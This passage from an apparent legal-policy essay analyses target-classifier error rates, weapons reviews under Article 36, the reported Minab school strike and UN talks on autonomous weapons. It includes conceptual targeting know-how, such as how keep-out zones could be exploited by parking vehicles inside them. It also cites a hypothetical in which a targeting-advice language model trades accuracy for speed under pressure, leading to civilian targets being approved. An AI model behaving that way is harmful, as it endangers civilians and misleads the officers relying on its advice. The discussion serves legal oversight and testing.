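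Suppose a commander expects a weapon to hit 20 armoured vehicles and two buses. Sari's approach could permit the launch if the weapon's confidence in each target met the standard of doubt and no feasible human check would do better. The ICRC calls a similar case an indiscriminate attack, in which a weapon is sent to attack troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Both approaches would probably permit launching a weapon into an area where the only vessels were enemy warships. A designer who wants to satisfy both should restrict the area until very little depends on the classifier, and still require the weapon to confirm each target.

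Sari adds that nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders until the weapon has chosen a target. The weapon could then send its images to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Breaking off is the easiest option to specify, for example as "abort if the sensor detects a person within 50 metres". But soldiers often stand near their own vehicles, so with this rule the weapon would abandon many lawful attacks. It would also fail to detect a family inside a house.

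### Changing what the weapon encounters

In traffic with 20 armoured vehicles and 200 school buses, about half of the declarations made by Trumbull's munition are wrong. The table compares ways to reduce that share. In the options with a second look, the weapon attacks only if both looks indicate an armoured vehicle.

| Change | Armoured vehicles declared | Buses declared | Correct declarations |
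|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 20 | 50% |
| Keep-out zones reduce the buses encountered to 20 | 19.8 | 2 | 91% |
| Second look with independent errors | 19.6 | 2 | 91% |
| Second look with partly shared errors | 19.6 | 6.5 | 75% |
| Second look with the same errors | 19.8 | 20 | 50% |
| Keep-out zones and an independent second look | 19.6 | 0.2 | 99% |

The row for partly shared errors uses the earlier example of dust on the road, in which both looks misidentify 3.25% of buses.

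A better classifier could also reach 91% by cutting its error rate on buses from 10% to 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 300 buses without an error, and the result might not hold for wartime buses with mattresses on their roofs. Planners can assess a keep-out zone by counting the buses in it, and the zone protects those buses whatever they look like. It also protects the ambulances and tractors inside it, even if testers never tested the classifier on such vehicles.

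Limits on target type and time can avoid the need for distinctions that a classifier cannot make from an image. If a weapon may attack only tanks, its classifier does not have to distinguish lorries carrying soldiers from lorries carrying refugees. If its mission lasts ten minutes, there is less time for soldiers to abandon a vehicle or for civilians to move into the area.

But a smaller envelope does not always make each declaration more reliable. If the keep-out zones also contained 18 of the 20 armoured vehicles, the weapon would encounter two armoured vehicles and 20 buses, and half its declarations would still be wrong. The zones raise the share of correct declarations only if they exclude a larger proportion of buses than of targets. Halving the flight time might halve the number of buses hit without changing that share. An enemy that works out where the zones are can also park its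 armoured vehicles inside them.

States have written measurable limits like these into treaties before. The ICRC points out that a 1907 convention requires certain sea mines to become harmless if they break loose from their moorings. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts from its ban some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition can detect and engage a single target and has self-destruction and self-deactivation features. An inspector can check these limits without deciding whether an attack was lawful.

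### Trumbull's three measures

In Articles of War, Trumbull suggests three measures that reduce different risks: flying the munition at night, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and using a smaller warhead in towns.

A school bus is unlikely to have children on board at night, so a mistaken strike would probably kill fewer people. The bus would still be a civilian object, and darkness alone would not make the classifier less likely to attack it. But the bus would probably be parked at a school, where a keep-out zone can protect it.

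Suppose the weapon searches 100 square miles containing 50 schools, and 180 of the 200 buses spend the night at those schools. If the 500-foot circles do not overlap, they cover about 1.4% of the area. Excluding them removes 90% of the buses from the search and brings the share of correct declarations to 91%. By day, most buses would be on the roads and the same circles would protect far fewer of them, so the distance rule depends heavily on the night rule.

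An engineer would need to tighten the wording. The 500 feet should be measured from the edge of the school grounds, because a circle around a point on the map might leave out part of a large car park. The distance needs a margin for navigation errors, including errors from enemy jamming. The map of schools needs a maximum age. Testers would also need to remeasure the error rate on parked buses at night, because a cold bus in the dark may look different to the sensor from a moving one in daylight.

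A smaller warhead protects people near a correctly identified target, but it does not prevent misidentification. Halving the blast radius cuts the area covered by 75%. If people are spread evenly around the target, the expected number within the blast falls by the same proportion.

Commanders can use these measures only if developers have built the controls into the weapon and operators know how to use them. If a munition has one warhead size and cannot store keep-out zones, the commander can adjust little except the time and place of launch.

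### What makes a precaution feasible

Because feasibility depends on the circumstances, the same target may call for different checks at different times. Under New Zealand's manual, commanders should consider the reconnaissance resources available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and the risk to their forces of gathering more. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, people could die during ten minutes of extra surveillance, but a planner who wants to strike an arms depot can usually wait for another satellite image.

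An uncrewed weapon changes this assessment because it has no crew to put at risk. A low pass that would be too dangerous for a pilot may be reasonable for a drone, although it uses fuel and may alert the enemy. More checks may therefore be feasible for the drone than for the crewed aircraft it replaces.

A weapon's speed can also prevent checks. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot blame the autonomous weapon for a missed precaution if another available weapon would have made that precaution feasible. Sari agrees that, other things being equal, people should take part when they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine. But Sari would let the machine do all the checking when involving people would slow the attack enough to eliminate its military advantage, as long as the machine met the standard of doubt and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian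 harm.

A force can test part of that justification with data. If enemy launchers typically stay in place for 20 minutes and a human check takes two minutes, the delay is a poor reason to omit the check. If they leave after 90 seconds, the argument for omitting it is much stronger, at least for launchers.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that better technology raises the standard, but this is harder to settle. Sari cites the lawyer Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states must develop the information-gathering capabilities their resources allow. One drawback is that the better-equipped side faces the stricter duty, which could discourage a state from buying sensors that protect civilians. Owning a sensor also does not make it available for every attack, because another unit may need it more urgently.

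Still, it would be strange to ignore a thermal camera that is already overhead and could check a vehicle in five seconds. A specification can account for availability with a conditional rule. For example, the weapon might have to wait for a second sensor if one can arrive within five minutes and no friendly troops are under fire. The force would need to review these conditions whenever it acquired new equipment.

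### Targeting at speed in Iran

The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Shoker and Dorsey report that it carried out more strikes in 100 hours than in the first six months of its campaign against Islamic State. They worry that this pace overwhelmed people's capacity to verify targets independently.

No published figure appears to exist for how long people spent on each target in Iran. The 20-second figure often quoted in discussions of AI targeting comes from reports about Gaza. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours.

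If "hours" means five hours per target, checking 13,000 targets would have taken 65,000 hours, or about 214 analysts working eight hours every day for the 38 days. That is a large team, but the US military could have supplied it. Analysts could also have checked many fixed sites before the war began, so the pace of strikes is a weaker excuse for failing to check a building than for rushing a decision about a moving launcher.

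The monitoring group Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, or about one for every eight American targets. This ratio doesn't measure how often verification failed, because the count may include deaths from Israeli strikes and some of the dead were probably bystanders near lawful targets. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to know what the attacker believed each target was.

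On 28 February, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Erfan puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and it had public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base, and officers reportedly used that listing to set the missiles' coordinates without checking it against recent images.

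American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to US media reports relayed by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

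A maximum age for observations would probably have stopped the strike if it had applied to the evidence behind the listing. A test with planted out-of-date records could have shown Central Command whether Maven would flag them. Better image recognition would have helped only if somebody had given the system a recent image to compare with the listing.

It is hard to argue that this check was infeasible. Just Security notes that the target was a fixed building and that commercial satellite images showed its civilian use. It concludes that failing to verify current information violated the duty to take precautions, separately from the attack on a civilian object. Planners may have been preparing many targets at once, but the change had been visible for about a decade.

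The role of AI is less clear. An early internal inquiry blamed human error rather than the technology, according to Völkerrechtsblog, which doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. By September, officials were citing overreliance on AI alongside poor intelligence, old images and staff cuts. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these accounts. It says that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into operational decisions faster, with fewer opportunities to verify it. Outsiders could not judge how much each cause contributed because the Pentagon had not released its review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

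The strike also raises a question about the duty to keep verifying during an attack. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. Just Security reports that after the first missile, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second hit. It is not publicly known whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles or could have diverted the later ones. A specification could require a new image before each further strike on the same site, or an abort function for missiles in flight. Either would help only if somebody was watching and the missiles were far enough apart to leave time to act.

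Staffing also affects which precautions are feasible. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. If feasibility depended only on the staff available on the day of an attack, a force could lower its own legal standard by dismissing the people who check its targets. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia took a stricter view. Voss quotes its statement that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". A force that plans to strike hundreds of targets a day would therefore need enough analysts to check them before it launches the first missile.

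## How weapons reviews use test results

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This examination is called a weapons review. If the law would prohibit every use, the state may not field the weapon. If it would prohibit only some uses, the reviewer attaches conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon that a force could use against empty vehicles and buildings but not against people.

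Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They check that use against all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. The duty to review begins when the state first studies the weapon, although an early review can be brief. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review, even if the seller's government has already approved it, partly because manufacturers' claims about accuracy are not always true.

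### Whom the article binds

Article 36 requires the more than 170 parties to the Protocol to review new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 count that found fewer than 20 countries known to do so, which is at most about one party in nine. The real number may be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret, but Buchan thinks many parties probably do not meet the obligation.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty is also customary law. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, there are few non-parties whose behaviour could show that they feel bound anyway. Israel and the United States are the only non-parties known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects custom, while Israel praises reviews without calling them a customary duty.

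The ICRC derives a duty to review from another rule, the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks the duty is narrower. It would require a review before a weapon enters service, but not during its study and development, and would cover only the law of armed conflict. A lawyer reviewing a target classifier might therefore not see the labels until the developer has finished training on them.

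### What test results can show about an indiscriminate weapon

In every review, reviewers consider whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. Test results alone seldom settle this, since even Trumbull's munition might be lawful in a desert where there are no buses.

A reviewer who doesn't know what traffic the weapon will encounter can still calculate the likelihood ratio of a declaration, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. For Trumbull's munition it is 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. If a classifier declared half of all armoured vehicles and half of all buses to be targets, its ratio would be 1, and a force using a weapon that relied on that classifier could aim the weapon only by choosing where to launch it.

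A reviewer can also use the error rate to set a condition on use. If 99% of declarations must be right, Trumbull's munition could be used only where there are at least ten armoured vehicles for every bus. No treaty sets the 99% figure. The reviewer should calculate the condition from the highest error rate consistent with the test results, rather than the measured rate. A commander then has to estimate the mix of traffic, which may be difficult in a town but easy at sea.

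The outcome of a review also depends on how the state expects to use the weapon. If any lawful use were enough, however unlikely, a reviewer could approve almost any weapon. When an army is buying a munition for urban fighting, good test results in an empty desert are little evidence of how it will perform in normal use.

Buchan notes that commanders usually judge whether an attack meets the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, because they know the situation at the time. A reviewer cannot decide in advance whether a particular strike will be lawful, but can examine whether the weapon makes compliance harder and warn its users if it does.

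### From results to conditions

Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The invented results below show how a reviewer might turn such findings into conditions if the state wanted 95% confidence that the vehicle would mistake no more than 1 civilian in 1,000 for a combatant.

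| Conditions | Civilians shown | Mistakes | Upper 95% bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, stable ground, good weather | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | Permit |
| Slow, stable ground, bad weather | 300 | 0 | 1% | Test further |
| Fast, unstable ground, bad weather | 300 | 12 | About 6% | Prohibit |
| Fast, unstable ground, good weather | 0 | – | Unknown | Prohibit until tested |

The vehicle made no mistakes in either of the first two rows, so a supplier's summary might report 100% accuracy for both, even though the second provides only a tenth as much evidence. The last row is easy to overlook because a report organised around results leaves out conditions that nobody tested.

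Someone also has to define the conditions in terms that users can apply. "Good weather" could become a minimum visibility of two kilometres, and "slow" could become a maximum speed that the software enforces. If testers drove the vehicle at 10 and 40 kilometres an hour, the reviewer should set the limit at 10, because the tests don't show where between the two speeds its performance began to fall.

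These results would not be enough to approve the vehicle. The test would also need to include soldiers who were surrendering or wounded.

### What the reviewer needs to receive

In *New Capabilities in Warfare*, a 2012 article on the engineering side of weapons reviews, engineer Alan Backstrom and Australian military lawyer Ian Henderson argued that developers need to know the law that will govern a weapon's use, and that lawyers need to know how forces will operate it so they can write useful guidelines. They also warned that secrecy can prevent lawyers, engineers and operators from seeing each other's information. This is a particular problem for a target classifier, because interpreting its error rate requires knowing about the labels, the expected traffic and the people who check its output.

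An adequate file would bring this information together:

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Expected use | Target types, places, civilian traffic, mission length and number of weapons |
| Labels | Definitions, the evidence behind the ground truth, and the legal view they follow on disputed cases |
| Test record | The plan registered in advance, raw counts for each condition, exclusions and failed attempts |
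| Protected people and objects | Separate results for cases such as ambulances, buses and surrendering soldiers |
| Limits of the evidence | Untested conditions, known weaknesses and the results of attempts to fool the system |
| Operators | How often they missed planted errors when working at a realistic pace |
| Safeguards | Tests of the abort function, loss of the radio link and self-deactivation |
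| Approval | The exact software version, threshold, conditions on use and events that reopen the review |

The review file should include raw counts, because a reviewer cannot tell from "99.9% accuracy" whether the system made one mistake in 1,000 cases or 100 in 100,000. It should also include reports from people who disagreed with the supplier's conclusions.

Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but according to Buchan they need to understand the technology well enough to follow its training and test results. Article 36 leaves states free to assign the review to a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. A lone commander with a legal adviser will probably lack the technical knowledge and the time to review a complex classifier. The engineers who explain the file should not all work for the supplier, since the reviewer needs someone who can recognise a badly chosen set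 of confusers.

A large, well-designed test can show that a neural network's accuracy in distinguishing civilians is unlikely to be luck, even when nobody can explain it. For example, a system that mistook 1 bus in 100 would have almost no chance of classifying 3,000 independent buses without a mistake. Buchan's warning that unexplained success may be "more luck than judgement" is therefore too pessimistic about such tests. But an explanation becomes important when conditions change. The network that Shaya tested could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, and a reviewer who saw only its high score on familiar terrain would not have known to rule out its use on new terrain.

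Buchan says technical experts must convince reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, a reviewer could restrict the system to defensive use or stable environments, or require constant human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the state should not field the system.

### Decision-support software

Whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets depends mainly on what counts as a "means" of warfare. Buchan uses the lawyer Justin McClelland's definition, which includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Under this definition, Lavender qualifies because it helps people identify enemy fighters, even though people make the final decision. Gospel (also called Habsora) and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes, also qualify. Software that maps terrain or helps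 an aircraft navigate does not qualify.

The United States reviews "weapons or weapon systems", a narrower category. A classifier inside a loitering munition would presumably count as part of the weapon system, as a missile's targeting sensor does for the Netherlands and Switzerland. A classifier that puts a vehicle on an analyst's list might not count, although a mistake by either could kill the same people. Lawyers are still debating whether decision-support systems trigger the duty to conduct a review, according to *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law.

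Buchan's reading fits the purpose of the article better, because a state could otherwise avoid a review by adding a person who approves each target in a few seconds. But the reading makes it hard to decide which systems need a review. The listing that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab was in an intelligence database, which also affects offensive capability. If every database that contributes to targeting needs a full review, lawyers will have little time for each one. A sensible compromise would be to examine most closely the software that scores or ranks targets, and to check how it handles old or conflicting records from other systems.

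A review of decision-support software can also consider harms that don't come from misidentification, since checking accuracy alone would miss them. Buchan points out that Where's Daddy? creates a clear risk of civilian deaths even when it finds the right person, because that person is at home. The reviewer should require a careful estimate of harm to bystanders before each attack and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller weapon.

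### Retraining and other changes

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change. Software that defends a state's own computer networks would need another review if programmers modified it to attack enemy networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not.

Retraining a classifier falls somewhere between these examples. The weapon may look the same and have the same purpose but make different mistakes. Adding a target type is plainly a material change, because the reviewer has never considered whether the system can recognise that type. Lowering the decision threshold should also count as material, because it could quadruple the false alarm rate without altering the network.

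Small changes are harder to deal with because they can add up unnoticed. Suppose a classifier mistakes 0.10% of buses for armoured vehicles when it passes its review, and each monthly update adds 0.01 percentage points. No single update looks important, and a test that could detect such a small increase would be enormous. After a year the rate is 0.22%, more than double the original. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the lawyers reviewed, as well as with the previous month's.

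A new review can also be necessary when the software stays the same. Buchan argues that one is required if the state's legal obligations change, for instance when it joins a treaty. Moving a weapon from a desert to a city seems an equally good reason, since it changes the expected use that the first review was based on.

If a classifier continues to learn during a mission, the version used in an attack may be untested. The simplest condition a weapons review can set is to prohibit such learning. The force can still collect images during the mission and use them to train a later version.

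### Assessment after fielding

Buchan thinks Article 36 requires another review after a material change but not continuous review throughout a weapon's life. Kwik is more concerned about mistakes that become apparent only after a weapon enters service, even though nobody has changed it. Kwik proposes "iterative assessment", in which a force uses evidence from each deployment to update its reviews and its decisions about later attacks.

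In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, a force tests an autonomous drone carefully, including on people in typical local dress. During a month of operations, the drone kills several civilians because it misclassifies a traditional clothing pattern when viewed from a particular angle. Several platoons report similar incidents. Kwik treats the first deaths as a genuine accident, since nobody could reasonably have known about the problem, but argues that the force could have prevented some of the later ones.

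Sharing reports can reveal a fault that one platoon's reports would not. Suppose each of ten platoons has one mistake in 300 encounters with civilians, and the review accepted a limit of 1 in 1,000. A drone exactly at the limit would make at least one mistake in 300 encounters about 26% of the time, so no platoon has strong evidence of a fault. Together, the platoons have ten mistakes in 3,000 encounters, while a drone at the limit would average three. Such a drone would make ten or more only about 0.1% of the time.

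Kwik's other case is a language model that advises officers on targets. Officers under pressure phrase their questions urgently, and the model responds by putting speed ahead of accuracy. After a month, a non-governmental organisation reveals that many of the approved targets were civilian. Kwik notes that a more stressful test might have exposed this behaviour, but the testers might still have phrased their questions differently because they knew the situation was simulated.

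Forces will often find it hard to collect the necessary evidence. Impact may destroy the munition's images, and investigators may never visit the site to establish who died. To calculate an error rate, the force also needs to know how many civilians the classifier correctly rejected as targets. A reviewer could therefore require that the weapon transmit its images and scores before impact, and that the force investigate a sample of strikes that drew no complaints.

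The review could also set a rule in advance for suspending the weapon, such as four confirmed mistakes in 1,000 encounters. A weapon with an error rate at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would trigger this rule about 2% of the time. A single mistake that revealed a clear pattern, such as the clothing in Kwik's example, should be enough to restrict use immediately.

Kwik presents iterative assessment as best practice and accepts that stricter readings of the law may not require it. A broader reading could base it on the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians. The legal argument for it becomes much stronger once a force knows about a particular failure. A commander who has read the platoons' reports and sends the same drone to the same area without new precautions can no longer claim that the next death was unforeseeable.

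### The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

The US Department of Defense's January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to go through realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review at each stage. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approval when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work.

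The directive calls for a standard of reliability that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. This principle is sensible and resembles an error budget that allows fewer mistakes when each could kill more people. But the directive does not specify an error rate, a confidence level or a minimum number of test cases.

The United Kingdom reviews weapons as a party to the Protocol. According to Buchan, it itself reviews even equipment that another country's forces already use, and its defence ministry said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would prompt another review. British reviewers also consider how the law may develop, presumably to avoid spending money on a weapon that a treaty might soon prohibit.

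Australia, also a party, published a guide to its weapons reviews in 2024. Its reviewers can find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations", which is the kind of result needed for a classifier that performs unevenly. According to the guide, Australia will extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover every stage from the first idea to service in the field. This goes further than Buchan thinks Article 36 requires.

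None of the three countries appears to publish a numerical standard that a target classifier must meet. A single number would make little sense for both a missile-defence gun at sea and a munition over a town, and detailed test results could help an enemy design decoys. But states could publish their method without revealing the results. They could say, for instance, what confidence level they use, whether they count mistakes per civilian object, and who checks the supplier's data. Outsiders could then judge whether a review could find a bad classifier.

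The United States has cut the staff who could provide some of this evidence. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapons independently of the people buying them. In a memo of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

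The armed services have their own testers, so operational testing continued after the cut. But fewer independent people remained to notice an unrepresentative test or a convenient exclusion, and a lawyer reviewing a classifier can seldom find such problems alone. Over the same year, the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians lost about three-quarters of its staff, according to Shoker and Dorsey's figures. That September, Hegseth told senior officers there would be no more "overbearing rules of engagement". His remark suggests why civilian protection had become a lower priority, but it was not an official explanation for the centre's cuts.

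### The UN draft and the November 2026 decision

The chair of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) repeatedly revised the group's draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). The version of 18 December 2025 says that states, "in addition to their legal obligations", should conduct legal reviews and review modifications that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. It also says they should test systems, including through realistic simulations, and reduce bias in data and automation bias among users. It sets no error rate or minimum amount of testing.

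The word "should" caused some of the disagreement. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, pointed out in March that reviews are already an obligation under Article 36. It wanted the whole section to become the basis for binding rules.

Delegates also disagreed on details at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the United Kingdom asking for reviews of changes with a "material impact", because reviewers are more familiar with that standard. Ukraine wanted to keep separate provisions for new and modified systems. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine supported a reference to realistic simulations, while the United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary".

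The British position is reasonable for a system that testers can examine thoroughly in the field, but less convincing for a classifier that might encounter people surrendering, because real examples of surrender are scarce.

By the last day, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must". According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, said it understood this to mean only that each state should conduct reviews under its own existing obligations. On that reading, the stronger word adds no duty for states outside the Protocol.

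A more important change was the removal of a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. That paragraph would have given a failed review a clear consequence. In a United Nations transcript from 3 September, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand regret its deletion. Chile also complains that the text no longer gives explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability.

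The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair called the agreed elements a "monumental result", according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting for the November conference. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide later whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine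 accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

The decision does not change existing duties under Article 36, but a classifier now in development could enter service around the time the group finishes its work. If states then accept the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a system designed to recognise lorries carrying soldiers could become unlawful soon after passing its review. A reviewer who looks ahead, as the British do, might ask the developer to let the force switch off that target type without retraining the whole system.

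## Whether legal judgment can be expressed as error rates

With enough testing, a weapons reviewer can be confident that a classifier mistakes no more than 1 bus in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. Some lawyers and campaigners deny that such a figure could ever show that an attack was lawful. Their objections range from the logic of probability to human dignity, and improving the classifier would address only some of them.

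### This target or targets of this kind

Courts ask what an attacker knew about a particular target. Sari gives the example of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991. The Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. The mere possibility that enemy forces were inside the walls was no defence. An error rate, by contrast, describes a class of cases, so a system whose declarations are right 95% of the time may still be wrong about a particular target.

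Every object also belongs to many classes, which may have different error rates. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference-class problem. Suppose a system declares that a lorry is a military transport. It is night, the lorry is on the road to a hospital, and a tarpaulin covers its load. The test records, with invented numbers, contain these earlier declarations:

| Lorries declared military | Cases | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
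|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 93–96% |
| At night | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–94% |
| At night, on a hospital road | 20 | 12 | 60% | 36–81% |
| At night, on a hospital road, under a tarpaulin | 2 | 2 | 100% | 16–100% |

The lorry belongs in all four rows. A commander who required 90% certainty could attack based on the first row but not the third. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but somebody still has to decide whether 20 cases are enough.

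*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* describes a hypothetical mistake of this kind. A security officer at a public event trusts a radar system with a good record of detecting small drones. Every drone in its training and test data had fixed wings. Attackers send one with rotors, and the system misses it. The accuracy figure was correct only for fixed-wing drones, and the officer had no way of knowing that.

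The best reply to the objection is that the attacker thinks the target is military because of the sensor's result, not because of its error rate. Imagine two attackers on a road where 95% of the lorries are military. One attacks the next lorry without looking. The other uses a sensor that responds differently to military and civilian lorries, and attacks only if it declares the lorry military. Only the second has evidence about the particular lorry, because a civilian one would probably have produced a different result. Strugar's defence resembled the first attacker's reasoning. The sensor's error rates show how much weight to give its result. Its predictive value alone would not be enough, since a useless sensor that declared every lorry military would also be right 95% of the time on that road.

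The reference-class problem also applies to human identification. A soldier who recognises a lorry by its outline relies on experience of other lorries. The law relies on generalisations too. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. Judging whether such a belief is reasonable requires some idea of what that kind of information usually indicates.

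People do have one advantage over classifiers, which is that they may recognise when a case is unlike those in their training. A soldier might do this on noticing a child's bicycle tied to the back of a lorry. The bicycle will affect a classifier's output only if training made bicycles relevant or the system has a check for unfamiliar objects. But tired soldiers also overlook such details, and finding out how often requires measuring an error rate.

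### Careful conduct and low error rates

Article 57 requires care rather than results, so a low error rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. A commander who ignores a report of refugees on the road and launches has breached the duty to verify, even if the weapon misidentifies only 1 lorry in 10,000 and this attack happens to hit only tanks.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, connects this to the Rendulic Rule, under which courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule comes from an American war crimes trial of German generals after the Second World War. Wood compares an infantry soldier clearing a trench with the pilot of a fast aircraft. The soldier may be able to see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while the pilot cannot. The Protocol protects people who "should be recognized" as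 out of the fight, so it demands more of the soldier.

Applied carelessly, this reasoning would give attackers an advantage for using bad equipment, because an attacker with a poor camera would have less to recognise. The duty to choose weapons with a view to sparing civilians prevents some of this, but it does not cover wounded soldiers. A force could measure the effect by filming the same scene with a better and a worse camera and counting the wounded people visible only in the better footage.

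Error rates can therefore serve as evidence of what the attacker knew and what alternatives there were. Wood argues that the less predictable a weapon is, the fewer missions a commander may use it for. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, the duty of constant care would require a state to use it. Applying either argument requires comparing error rates.

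Error rates can also help investigators after attacks have taken place. Suppose careful units make an average of one mistake in 1,000 attacks and careless units make six. Four mistakes in 1,000 attacks would be nearly nine times as likely for a careless unit as for a careful one, which would be a good reason to investigate. But the unit may have had harder targets, and the total cannot show which of the four mistakes, if any, involved a lack of care.

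### Judgment in context

Many critics think distinction requires an understanding of people that machines lack. In an example from Human Rights Watch that Heller discusses, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it, where a person could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about surrender, which he considers a matter of recognising an intention.

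According to Sari, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems cannot do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. A soldier ordered to attack every lorry on a road can hold fire when one is towing an ambulance. An autonomous weapon given the same order will hold fire only if its design allows for that kind of exception.

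Wood also lists a 2020 article by Elliot Winter among the critics, but the passages Heller quotes from it are favourable to machines. Winter writes that machines observe at least as well as people and now match them at recognising objects. Any obstacle must therefore lie in judging what the recognised objects mean.

Heller first replies that the law requires less mind-reading than critics suppose. Soldiers surrender by clearly expressing an intention to do so, for instance by laying down their weapons and raising their hands. An aircraft's crew can waggle the wings, and a ship's crew can lower the flag. Someone who wants to stop fighting but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. Many forms of direct participation in hostilities are outward acts too, such as firing at soldiers or carrying ammunition to the front line. Heller quotes the ICRC's guidance that even an act's link to one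 side of the conflict depends on the act's objective purpose, not the person's state of mind.

On Heller's account, an attacker does not need to know what a person carrying a crate is thinking, but still needs to know whether the crate contains ammunition and where it is going. A sensor may be unable to detect these facts even though they are objective.

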